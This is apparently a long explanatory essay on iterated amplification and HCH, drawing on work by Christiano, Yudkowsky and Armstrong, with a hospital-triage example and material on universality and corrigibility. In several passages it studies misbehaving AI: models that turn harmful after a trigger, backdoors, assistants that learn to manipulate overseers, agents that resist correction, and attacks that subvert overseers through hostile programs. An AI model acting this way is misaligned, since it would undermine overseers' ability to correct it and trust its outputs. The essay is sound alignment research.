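The two people have to be equally careful, because a careless clerk makes mistakes whatever their values are. If the answer changes, the person's values matter, but an unchanged answer shows much less, since two people who disagree about nearly everything may still agree about that case. To conclude that the person's values can't affect the output, one has to consider every question the system might receive, or show from the instructions that the person never has a choice.

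### Eight patients and three places

A hospital has eight patients who need the same treatment but can treat only three. Its board decides to treat the patients who would gain the most years of life. Doctors estimate how long each patient would live with and without the treatment, and the difference is the patient's score.

| Patient | Age | Years left without treatment | Years left with treatment | Score |
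|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| B | 31 | 3 | 28 | 25 |
| C | 38 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| D | 45 | 1 | 23 | 22 |
| E | 53 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| F | 60 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| G | 67 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| H | 74 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

In the first version of the system, the overseer is a clerk called Ruth. Eight copies of Ruth each subtract one number from another, and a ninth sorts the scores and returns the top three, which are B, D and F. Ruth thinks that young people should come first because they have had the least life so far. If Walter replaces her, who is just as careful but thinks that old people should come first because they have paid for the hospital the longest, the three places still go to B, D and F. Walter may be sorry to put the 74-year-old last, but he gets the same result as Ruth when he subtracts 1 from 6. Their answers would also match for any other set of figures.

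The result still depended a lot on people's values. If the board had decided to treat the patients with the least time left, D, F and H would have had the places. The doctors' values matter too. An estimate of 28 years for patient B looks like a plain fact to the clerks, but a doctor who identifies with younger patients may be more hopeful about them, and a few extra years can move a patient up the list. A swap test on the clerks would miss both influences because it keeps the board's rule and the doctors' figures fixed. Finding them requires swapping the board members and the doctors as well.

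The second version drops the score. Each copy of the overseer receives the records of two patients and the question "Which of these two should have priority?", with no rule for answering it. Eight patients make 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), each with its own judgment question. A fixed rule then gives the three places to the patients who win the most comparisons.

Ruth always prefers the younger patient. Patient A wins seven comparisons, B wins six and C wins five, so these three get the treatment. Walter always prefers the older patient, and his top three are H, G and F. Their lists have no patients in common, although both had the same records, question and counting rule.

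No single reply has much influence. If Ruth reverses just one of her 28 replies, the same three patients still get the places in 21 cases. Reversing her choice between C and D gives C's place to D, and each of the other six reversals produces a tie for a place. In those six cases, whoever wrote the strategy's tie-breaking rule decides which patient to treat, so a rule that looks like a minor detail can settle a question of life and death.

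Only the second version could extend Ruth's judgment to a ward too large for her to assess alone, and it would extend Walter's equally well. So the system must pass their values on to the output to act on what they care about, but this is no sign that the output will be good. A patient who feared a prejudiced overseer might reasonably prefer the clerks, if the board had chosen a decent rule.

### The same theorem for acceptable and unacceptable plans

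One can also keep the same people and replace the problem with its complement, which has the same inputs but with the answers "yes" and "no" exchanged. For example, the complement of "Does this number contain an even number of 1s?" is "Does it contain an odd number of 1s?" A class of problems is closed under complement if it contains the complement of every problem in it.

PSPACE, EXP and R are all closed under complement. *Complexity Classes*, by Allender, Loui and Regan, defines PSPACE and EXP in terms of deterministic Turing machines, which never have more than one possible next step. Swapping "accept" and "reject" in such a machine's table produces a machine that goes through the same positions, using the same number of steps and amount of tape, but gives the opposite answer. The same swap works for R because every machine that solves a problem in R always stops with an answer.

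In the parity example, swapping the two verdicts at the blank square gives a strategy for the opposite question. The messages going down the chain stay the same, so copies 2, 3 and 4 cannot tell which question they are helping to answer.

Suppose somebody has defined "acceptable plan" precisely enough for a computer to decide which plans are acceptable within the resources that one of these classes allows. This is a far bigger assumption than any in the power proofs. If it holds, the theorem provides a strategy under which every optimal model outputs "yes" for exactly the acceptable plans. Because the class is closed under complement, the theorem also provides a strategy under which every optimal model outputs "yes" for exactly the unacceptable ones.

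The two systems give the same information, so it is fair to object that only the labels have changed. A careful user could work with a system that recognises unacceptable plans by avoiding every plan that got a "yes". The effect depends on how people use the information. The difference becomes more serious when the system has to find plans instead of judging them, and yes-or-no answers are enough for that. Suppose that an acceptable plan exists and that plans consist of 1,000 binary digits. The user asks whether any acceptable plan begins with 1. If the answer is "yes", the user takes 1 as the first digit, and if it is "no", the first digit must be 0. The user keeps that digit, asks about the second in the same way, and has a complete plan after 1,000 questions.

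These search questions stay within the same three classes. A machine can try every plan in turn and reuse its memory each time, so the search is in PSPACE if checking one plan is. Exponentially many checks of exponential length still take exponential time, and a finite list of checks will finish if each check does. If the user asks for unacceptable plans instead, the same 1,000 questions produce one.

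Exchanging verdicts doesn't work for NP or NEXP, which are usually defined using nondeterministic machines. These machines can make several attempts at once, and accept if any attempt succeeds. Allender and colleagues give the example of a machine that recognises composite numbers by guessing two factors and multiplying them. For 15, the guess 3 × 5 succeeds and the guess 2 × 7 fails. After the exchange, 2 × 7 would count as a success, so the machine would wrongly classify 15 as not composite. This hardly matters in practice for a scheme that accesses NEXP, such as debate with cross-examination, because the definition of access requires its "no" answers to be correct too. The user can read them as "yes" answers to the opposite question.

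A theorem that holds equally for a problem and its opposite can't be evidence that a scheme favours one of them. Evidence of that would have to concern the people who choose the problem, write the strategy or use the answer. This symmetry is not an argument against amplification, since every ordinary computer has it too.

### The strategy's writer gets what it specifies

A strong reply is that the power proofs are good news for alignment, because they guarantee that the output at the optimum is exactly what the strategy specifies. Training on users' ratings, for example, offers no such guarantee. An optimal model cannot pursue goals of its own on the questions the theorem covers, because any departure from the correct answer would make it less than optimal. A reader made a related point in the comments under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, that the result reduces trusting the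 model to "trusting that the model has reached the optimal equilibrium". That is a much narrower concern than everything a powerful model might do.

Fidelity to the strategy would be worth little if it made an aligned system too weak to compete with unaligned ones, because people with hard problems will be tempted to use whatever system solves them. If amplification could reach only P, it would add nothing to what the proofs already assume a person can do alone, and it would be little help in finding faults in another AI system's work. Another reader compared the results to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm reaches the best policy if it has unlimited data and computing power. No real system meets those conditions, but the reader trusted algorithms with such proofs more than those without.

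Both parts of this reply are sound, but the model follows the strategy as written, which may differ from what its writer intended. Perhaps the hospital's board wanted to help the patients in greatest need and thought the life-years score would do so. Under that score, Patient H, who has one year left, comes last. A perfectly optimal system would repeat the board's mistake in this and every similar case, and the clerks would have no occasion to point it out.

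The reply also works best for tasks where amplification is least necessary for alignment. If somebody can write down exactly what they want from a multiplication or a chess analysis, they mostly need the system to follow those instructions. But Christiano and colleagues wanted amplification for tasks like setting economic policy, where nobody can write such instructions. A proof that replaces Hugh with a set of rules guarantees that the answer follows from the rules, but somebody still has to get Hugh's values into them.

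### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) describes another person who follows rules without contributing anything personal, a case philosophers have argued about for decades. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some symbols with others. Unknown to him, the symbols include a story and questions about it. The story might be about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burnt, and one question might be whether he ate it. By following the rules, Searle sends out symbols that a Chinese speaker would read as a sensible answer. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he has everything the program could give him and still understands no Chinese.

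The best-known objection is the systems reply, according to which the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. That system consists of the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

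The philosopher David Cole's version of the objection bears directly on values. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, what the person in the room had for breakfast or thinks of Mao. The answers are not Searle's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole holds that Searle's traits, apart from his industriousness, are "causally inert" in producing them. The swap test makes the same exception by requiring both people to be equally careful. Cole argues that if anybody understands the Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, with "beliefs and desires bestowed by the program and its database".

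Cole adds that one program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language. Ruth could do something similar at the hospital. If the board gave her the rule "youngest first" in the morning and "oldest first" in the afternoon, she would produce her own ranking and then Walter's, without changing her mind.

If swapping the clerks changes nothing, their values have no effect on the output, but the systems reply implies that the system might still have values that none of them share. Philosophers disagree about whether a system can have a mind separate from those of its clerks. Roger Penrose, for example, found it very implausible that a crowd the size of India's population could, by carrying out an algorithm, create an understanding that none of them was aware of. The swap test works whichever side is right, because it only tests where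 the differences between answers come from.

Someone who only follows rules can understand the work without their values affecting the output. If a fluent reader of Chinese took Searle's place and followed the same rules, they would produce the same symbols. Searle would say that something important had changed, since somebody in the room now understood the questions, but the reader's opinions would still have no effect on the answers. Ruth is in this position at the hospital. She could memorise the board's rule, do all nine tasks herself and know exactly which patients would lose, and the places would still go to B, D and F.

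The systems reply, if it is right, would also be much more reassuring about understanding than about alignment. A researcher who hopes to build a machine that understands Chinese can accept understanding anywhere in the system. But an aligned system has to do what particular people want, and those people might be afraid of exactly this, that values arise somewhere in the system without belonging to any of them. Searle remarked that we say automatic doors know when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. A system of clerks is a tool in this sense, but it extends the purposes of the people who wrote its rules and chose its questions, rather than those of the clerks.

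## Checking whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

A developer who worries about clerks could hire only kind and honest ones, but the swap test shows that their kindness would have no effect on the sums. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system made up entirely of well-meaning people is not necessarily aligned. His critique appears with Christiano's replies in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

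### Good people who cannot see what they are working on

Yudkowsky compares the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole to Searle's Chinese room argument in reverse. Searle inferred that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the man inside doesn't. A developer who accepts the idea infers that a system must have good intentions because the people who do its work have them. Yudkowsky rejects both arguments. If the room understands Chinese but Searle, working inside it, doesn't, he can't express his own taste in food when the room orders at a restaurant.

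His counterexample is about Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for somebody without calculus to use it in a design. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The slope of the error shows which way to adjust them, and the curvature helps to show how far. A full table of curvatures, the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. One way to avoid writing out the table is to compare the slope at two nearby settings:

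curvature along v ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

Here θ is the list of parameters, v is the direction of a possible adjustment, g gives the slope, and ε is a small number such as 0.001.

Yudkowsky imagines copies of a person who each work for only one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and with enough time to learn algebra. One copy might receive two lists of numbers, subtract one from the other and divide the result by 0.001. Even a very good person could do this perfectly without learning that the numbers describe a neural network, or whether the network will detect tumours or guide missiles. Yudkowsky adds that letting the copies depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they understand neither the method nor the thinking that uses it.

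The example refutes the premise that "any system composed of aligned subagents is aligned". It doesn't show that every such system is misaligned. Yudkowsky asked Christiano for a narrower premise that would be true and still support amplification.

Every clerk in the power proofs is in the same position as Yudkowsky's saint, but people in an amplified system needn't be. Someone proving a lemma knows what they are proving, and someone choosing between two hospital patients knows what is at stake. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether people can reach superhuman results while still understanding their own part in them. Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and in which nobody sees the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos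 could do good things, but he wasn't sure that one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel. Christiano thought the question was how far people can split up thinking, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

The bureaucracy would also have no external score to correct its errors. AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano had offered as a model of amplification, searches through possible moves, trains a network to predict the results, and uses the network to strengthen the next search. The rules of Go determine who won, so training can correct a network that overrates its moves. Amplification can rely only on the judgment that the people in the bureaucracy would eventually reach. Yudkowsky concluded that it can work only if those people would become very smart given unlimited time. Christiano agreed that it can do no better than letting a person think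 for arbitrarily long, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

### The induction that amplification needs

Christiano had not relied on the premise that Yudkowsky refuted. He replied that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" but comes from specific optimisation pressures in the system. Yudkowsky had described one such pressure. If the bureaucracy is large enough to run an evolutionary search for outputs its own workers rate highly, he would expect the search to find ways of hacking the workers. Christiano agreed that aligned people can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do.

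His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding any, and repeat. Elsewhere he has said outright that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. He added that one aligned person who carries out a long enough computation faces the same problem. Alignment, or a related property such as corrigibility, therefore has to survive every round. Mathematicians call a property of this kind an inductive invariant. If G(X) means that X has the property, the argument has three parts:

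1. Base case: G(A₀). The first assistant has the property.
2. Amplification step: if G(Aₙ), then G(Amplifyᴴ(Aₙ)). A person working with copies of a good assistant makes a good system.
3. Distillation step: if G(Amplifyᴴ(Aₙ)), then G(Aₙ₊₁). A model that learns from a good system is good, provided that the system is smart enough to oversee the model's training.

Together these would imply G(Aₙ) for every n. Christiano finds it encouraging that each round is a small step. He argued in 2017 that people can have the help of an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they have to align one with an IQ of 200.

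When the person only executes rules, the amplification step fails. Suppose a power company wants a maintenance schedule, and honest clerks produce one by running a program one step at a time. The program's author has hidden a preference in it for spare parts that her brother sells. The base case holds, because the first assistant reports the result of each simple step honestly. The distillation step can also hold, with training adding no fault and the new model reproducing the schedules exactly. But the amplified system favours the brother's parts, even though every clerk and every assistant in it is honest. The clerks' good intentions were supposed to justify the amplification step, but they have no effect on the schedule.

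One could still prove the step for a particular strategy s by showing that s combined with a good assistant always makes a good system. This may be easy if s only adds up columns of figures, but the proof would be about s, not the people who follow it.

The power proofs use induction to show that each copy answers correctly. Correctness carries over from copy 4 to copy 3 because the machine's table determines what copy 3 has to reply. But no table determines what copy 3 would have to do to serve the user, so replacing "correct" with "aligned" leaves a gap in every step of the proof.

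### Inexact copies

Yudkowsky thought the most interesting idea in amplification was that exactly imitating a person avoids a problem he called "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers want a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can easily test whether a program does this, and reward a model for writing one that passes. It is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would write only what the programmer would have written, so its program would do nothing extra.

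But Yudkowsky expected that imitating a person exactly would take more ability than the person has. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So a model that could imitate a person perfectly might already be a dangerous superintelligence, and an inexact imitation might bring back the phone signals.

He also estimated what it would cost to catch an unfaithful imitation by comparing it with real people. Suppose a bad model inserts a harmful message one time in a million. It has to take this probability away from the genuine messages, so it gives each of them 0.999999 times the probability that an honest model does. Each comparison with a real person's message lowers the bad model's odds by the same factor, and after a million comparisons they have fallen to

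0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

of their starting value. Seven million comparisons are needed to reach odds of about a thousand to one. In this scenario a person thinks for a day to produce each message, so the test takes over 19,000 years of human work. Yudkowsky doubled the figure to allow for bad models that get lucky.

Christiano guessed that a cleverer test could need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad model. More importantly, he agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He wanted the amplified overseer to inspect the new model's reasoning during training, and other techniques to rule out rare disasters. An imitation could then be much less intelligent than the person, and make many mistakes, without doing harmful optimisation. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either the inspection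 or the other techniques turned out to be impossible.

### Drift over many rounds

Even if every copy were exact, the property might not mean the same thing in later rounds. The researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), argued that an AI is normally aligned only on certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter serves its user well as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Write Tₙ for the tasks that Aₙ takes on and Pₙ for the policies it can choose among. Armstrong accepted that some process could probably guarantee this:

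If Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ with Pₙ, then Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ with Pₙ.

But Aₙ₊₁ will take on the larger tasks Tₙ₊₁ with the greater powers Pₙ₊₁, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. A reader of a later post by Armstrong imagined an AI whose power use starts at one watt and grows tenfold with each round. Nobody would care about this flaw in the early rounds. After ten rounds the AI would use ten gigawatts, and after eighteen it would use more power than reaches the Earth as sunlight.

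Splitting up a task can also remove information needed for a good decision. Suppose a copy has to drive somebody to an important meeting, and a pigeon is in the road. The right choice depends on whether it is one of a city's many pigeons or the last male passenger pigeon. The copy would need either the full context or instructions that settle every such trade-off in advance. Giving every copy the full context defeats the purpose of splitting up the task, and Armstrong thought writing complete instructions for anything complicated was as hard as alignment.

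In later rounds, the person depends on assistants to summarise information and predict the results of each policy. Armstrong compared them to a king's ministers, who can push the king towards almost any decision by choosing which facts to mention. A shared bias is enough to cause this, even if the ministers don't conspire. The person's values are also vague and inconsistent. For example, someone who values friendship but never defines it may end up approving a world where "friendship" is only an empty ritual.

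Ordinary working habits could make this worse. Suppose the person asks many copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan the person likes. Distillation will then favour whatever gets the person's approval fastest, and Armstrong expected that a few more rounds of this could produce assistants highly skilled at manipulation. An overseer who distrusts the people in charge of later rounds might also have the assistants work out how to influence those people, perhaps for admirable reasons, and distillation would preserve that skill. Armstrong described the whole process as a random walk through possible minds, with only imperfect local checks on each step.

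Christiano later told Armstrong that his invariant was stronger than good behaviour on today's tasks. An aligned assistant must also judge more powerful successors in a way that preserves alignment, including the successors' own tendency to preserve it. Armstrong agreed that such a property would pass from round to round, but found it much less intuitive. He suspected that any candidate property would fail to carry over, be too narrow to make an AI safe, or already contain everything the developers needed. He thought the induction was less likely to make a significant contribution, and if it did, he expected it to need only a round or two.

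Smaller rounds reduce the jump in power that each check has to cover, but they require more rounds, and each one can fail. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving the property, and failures are independent, the property has a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

Most of Armstrong's objections don't apply to a clerk who follows a fixed strategy. A flattering summary can't change the result of a subtraction, and the rule is the same in round 50 as it was in round 1. A developer can prevent much of the drift by making the person more mechanical, but this also removes the judgment that could have kept the system on the user's side.

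### When the assistant outclasses the person

After enough rounds, the assistant may be better than the person at everything, including splitting up questions. In strong HCH, which allows follow-up messages, the person could then give the whole question to one copy of Aₖ and keep asking it to continue. A reader of Christiano's work objected that the person's management adds nothing at this point. In effect, Aₖ thinks for a long time and trains Aₖ₊₁ to reach the same answers faster. Developers could tell the person to keep splitting up questions anyway, but they might lose some capability.

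In the extreme case the person forwards every question and returns every reply unchanged, so H(q, M) = M(q). The HCH equation then becomes

M(q) = M(q)

which is true of every model, including a malicious one. In a real sequence of rounds, the model would tend to keep whatever aims it had acquired by the time the person stopped contributing.

An overseer who only follows an algorithm need not be a failure of amplification. Christiano has said the human isn't an essential part of amplification, and that developers might start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead. If the earlier rounds have produced an assistant with the right property, and it trains its successors well, the person can become superfluous without harm. But a person who only forwards messages can't correct an earlier round that went wrong, and in the power proofs the person is superfluous from the first step.

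### How harmful optimisation could arise inside HCH

Christiano argues that the people in HCH might also build something harmful by accident. An idealised HCH could contain 10¹⁰⁰ copies of a person, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The copies read one another's messages, so ideas that readers are more likely to pass on become more common, whether or not they are true or useful. With so many copies, this selection could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans.

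Natural selection produced creatures with goals of their own. Selection among ideas could likewise produce a pattern of messages that pursues some goal. The copies would carry out that goal much as neurons carry out a person's plans, and no copy would have to intend this or even notice it.

One of Christiano's readers worried about a universal answer that brainwashes anyone who reads it, which is a crude example of such a pattern. Another writer thought that more durable patterns would repair themselves. A string of flashing lights that makes people copy it exactly could stop working after one small copying error, while an ideology that teaches its followers to correct one another's errors would be much harder to get rid of.

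Clerks can't spread ideas by persuasion, because a table fixes every message they send. Harmful optimisation can still enter through the program they run, as the preference for the brother's parts did. In both cases, somebody would have to detect a purpose that doesn't show in any single message.

### Universality: knowing whatever a computation knows

Christiano hoped that the system as a whole could detect it. His *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) defines a property called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system A has this property if it knows whatever any simpler computation C knows.

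One can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may be a chess program or a neural network that doesn't answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If a chess program gives up its queen, one could assume that it is trying to win and infer that it expects to come out ahead. If a program outputs 1 for the number 97, and would have output 0 if 97 had been composite, one could say that it knows 97 is prime. An ascription isn't reasonable if the ascription, rather than the program, works out the answer, so a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't count as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

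Christiano then needed to define when A is better informed than C. He couldn't require A to be closer to the truth on every question, because C might make a lucky guess. True information can also make a particular belief less accurate. If a die shows 2 and someone learns only that the number is even, their probability for a 6 rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

He therefore made the comparison from a third point of view, such as that of the developers. Write 𝔼 for the developers' expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's, and 𝔼² for those that some reasonable procedure ascribes to C. A's beliefs dominate C's if

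𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the developers learn about what A and C believe, they still go by A's estimate.

Suppose C has designed a computer, and X is 1 if the design contains a backdoor an attacker could use and 0 otherwise. An analysis of C's workings suggests that C assigns a 90% probability to a backdoor, while A assigns 5%. If A dominates C, the developers should also assign 5% after learning both figures. They could reasonably do this only if they thought A had already taken account of the reasons for C's confidence.

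No fixed system can dominate every computation, since somebody can always write a more complicated one. Christiano's definition therefore lets the system A grow with the computation C, and A[C] is the version for dealing with C. The family of systems is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He was mainly interested in versions where A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C, because an overseer that needed vastly more computing power would be of little use.

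### What universality would secure

A universal overseer would help with the distillation step. Suppose a model that writes novels copies a passage from an obscure book. An ordinary overseer might never find the book, but a universal one knows that the passage is stolen if the model knows it. More generally, let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the overseer reward the model with its own estimate:

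r(a) = 𝔼¹[U(a)]

If the model chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ gets a higher reward, the overseer expects a₁ to be better. The developers trust the overseer's estimates over the model's and their own, so they also expect a₁ to be better. This argument depends on the model choosing the action with the highest reward and on the overseer trying to estimate what the user values.

This second assumption reintroduces values. Universality concerns what a system knows, and an overseer could know about a theft without objecting to it. Someone still has to ask the right question and want to act on the answer.

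Universality also may not reveal how a model will behave in the future. A model might behave well until somebody factors a certain enormous number, and then turn harmful. An overseer that knows everything the model knows today may miss this, because the model may have no belief about its own future behaviour. Hubinger pointed out a related gap, which is that a search for ways to betray the developers could leave its results in a network's weights as something like a lookup table, to which nobody would ascribe a belief in betrayal. The overseer therefore has to dominate the whole training process, including the search that filled the table.

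To guard against harmful optimisation inside HCH, Christiano proposed that HCH check its own work. He defined a filter and a filtered version of HCH that call each other. After a copy reaches an answer, the filter examines the record of all the questions and answers that led to it. The filter uses filtered HCH to find the best argument that something in the record is wrong, and then to judge whether the argument succeeds. If it does, the system returns a special symbol instead of the answer. The idea is that a harmful pattern able to subvert HCH must in some sense contain the knowledge of how to do so, so a universal HCH would have that knowledge too.

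To make the filter more reliable, Christiano runs the check three times and takes a majority vote. Suppose a computation of ordinary size turns harmful with probability ε, and a check uses k times as much computation and fails with probability kε. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three checks fail is about 3k²ε². With ε at one in a million and k at 10, this is three in ten billion. The chance could be much higher if some inputs make all three checks fail together, as a persuasive enough message might.

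The filter needs people who can recognise an argument that something has gone wrong. A clerk whose table contains only the steps of a Turing machine can't do this. A strategy could include a mechanical test for particular kinds of harm, but its author would have to know in advance what to look for.

### Whether HCH is universal

Nobody has shown that HCH is universal. Christiano presented universality as a hope, and his definition isn't yet precise enough for a proof because it doesn't formally define a "reasonable" ascription. Whether a system counts as universal also depends on who is assessing it. A debate with Alice as judge isn't universal from Christiano's point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

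The proof that strong HCH can solve every problem in R doesn't show that it is universal. With pointers, clerks can run any computation C that halts and report its output. If C is an image classifier, they will reproduce its label "dog" without discovering that it relied on a particular curve in the picture. Universality requires the system to answer questions about the curve too, and running C alone doesn't answer them.

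Christiano sketched how HCH might do this in some cases. Suppose C searched through many sets of axioms and kept one that predicts a body of data well. People in HCH can follow C's deductions and see that the data are probable if the axioms are true. By Bayes' rule, this makes the axioms more likely, and HCH can then derive whatever C derives from them.

The case is harder if C simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The positions of the atoms may determine whether Alice is happy, but no variable in the program is labeled with her mood. HCH would have to find a hypothesis that connects the atoms to Alice's mood, and Christiano hoped this wouldn't be much harder than the search that produced the simulation. He was most worried about computations that work without an argument a person could follow for why they work.

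Christiano also doubted that HCH would be universal if its people could receive any message, because some messages would make them behave badly. In *Towards formalizing universality* he therefore imagined restricting each person to a range of inputs small enough that they would behave reasonably on all of them. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot at once, such as when they judge whether a long story is believable. Restricting the inputs removes this knowledge from HCH, which then can't be universal from the point of view of somebody who has it. The developers would have to judge the system from a more limited point of view and then decide whether that view was good enough to keep them safe. He thought this was probably all right, but recognised that it risked begging the question.

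## Choosing how much the overseer sees, and what that does to corrigibility

A designer has to decide how much each copy of the overseer can read. In 2018 the alignment researcher William Saunders named two options, high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on each task and may read as much as time allows, such as a whole document. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only messages from a fixed, finite set, such as a question of a few words, and passes everything else along by pointer without opening it. Saunders at first assumed Christiano's overseers would read whole documents, but concluded from Christiano's newer essays that he wanted low-bandwidth oversight.

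The clerks in the power proofs also see very little, because they need no more to follow their rules. In low-bandwidth oversight, however, the designer limits what overseers see to protect people whose judgment the system is supposed to use.

### Fewer messages, fewer ways to mislead

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* (2018) starts with two ways a well-meaning person can go wrong. One is a random lapse. He imagines being struck, one day in a million, by an urge to watch the world burn. A large group can tolerate such lapses because its members are unlikely to have them at the same time. The other is being persuaded by a clever argument to sabotage the work. An argument that persuades one copy of a person will also persuade ten copies who read it. Christiano defines an attack as any series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, and security amplification as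 combining people into a group that is harder to attack than its members.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ the complexity of the basic questions that nobody can usefully split further. If

k⁰ < kᴬ

then the group can break a long message into pieces that are all too simple to contain an attack. To fool the group, an attacker needs something more complicated than what would fool one person. Groups made of groups should be harder still, until no attack is simple enough for anybody to find.

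Christiano measured complexity by how rarely a question would turn up by chance. Imagine a person who makes up questions at random by many different methods, and let μ(Q) be the probability of question Q. Then

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 1,024 tries has complexity 10. Half the time, the person thinks of some question, imagines splitting it into N parts, and picks one of the parts. This makes parts more common than they would otherwise be. "When did #1 happen?" could come from a question about whether #1 helped to cause the Great Depression, or from one about whether it followed from the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to the part Q′, then

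μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

With 16 parts, Q′ is simpler than Q₁ whenever Q₁ contributes less than 1/32 of the sum in brackets. This means that someone who sees only Q′ must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing that it came from Q₁, so the split must discard about five bits of information about the original question. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected somebody to find a better one. But the formula shows why the protection involves a tradeoff. A piece becomes safer as it reveals less about the original question, but the person who receives it then knows less about what they are helping to do.

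The protection also depends on the basic questions being safe, which a team could test. One person who makes up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano guessed that deliberately looking for trouble would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. At those rates, a team could find out whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions include an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ questions and unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders calculated that 10⁸ messages are enough to cover any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or about ten words of ordinary English, which is more predictable. With 10³⁰ messages, the limits rise to seven arbitrary words or about 38 ordinary ones.

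Christiano gave the example of a person who fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". He proposed a pointer system called meta-execution, in which one copy of the person might learn only that a message contains a list of words, another might look at a single word, and a third might handle the claim that #1 lacks property #2. Together they could work out what the message means without any of them reading the phrase. He later added that meta-execution can't provide this security on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

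In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his whole approach was doomed. He gave $3,000 to Eric Langlois, who used the main fact behind the power proofs as an objection. Because a system with pointers can run any program, a hostile question can contain a program, and the copies might carry it out even if no single message could corrupt any of them. Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker makes a computer run pieces of its own code in a new order, without adding any code. Saunders added that people who see only small pieces may find it harder to detect such a program. Tiny messages may therefore make each person safer but the system less safe, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

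### Corrigibility as a broad basin

The people in an amplified system are supposed to pass on a disposition, corrigibility, as well as answers. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano wrote that he wanted AI systems to help him find out whether he had built the right AI and correct any mistakes. He also wanted them to keep him informed, help him make better decisions and clarify his preferences, leave him in effective control of his resources, and make sure that his later AI systems do the same. He calls an agent with these properties corrigible. Other researchers had often used the word for narrower behaviour, such as respecting an off switch.

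Christiano expected an agent to have this disposition if it considers, for each action, what its overseer wants in the short term. Most overseers want to be able to switch their AI off, so the agent lets them. It doesn't need a very accurate model of a person to predict that they would object to a lie. The disposition is more fragile in an agent that pursues its overseer's long-term goals and accepts correction only as a means to them. If that agent is slightly wrong about those goals, it has a reason to resist the overseer's corrections.

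Christiano argued from this that corrigibility forms a "broad basin of attraction". An agent with only a rough picture of what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would like that picture to improve, so when it helps build a successor, it will try to give the successor a better picture than its own. Christiano compared such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the path after a stumble, rather than people on a balance beam, who fall off.

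A toy formula makes the difference clear. Let dₙ be the gap, after n rounds, between what the user wants and what the system takes the user to want:

dₙ₊₁ = r × dₙ + e

Here e is the new error in each round and r is the share of the old error that survives. Suppose the gap starts at zero and e is 0.01. If r is 1, as on the balance beam, the gap reaches 1 after 100 rounds. If r is 0.5, meaning each round corrects half the old error, the gap never exceeds 0.02. Christiano gave this answer to the worry that values would drift over many rounds. With such correction, the induction needs to preserve only a rough willingness to accept correction. An error large enough to destroy that willingness stops the process. A clerk who follows a fixed table never corrects an error in the table, because the clerk repeats it in every round.

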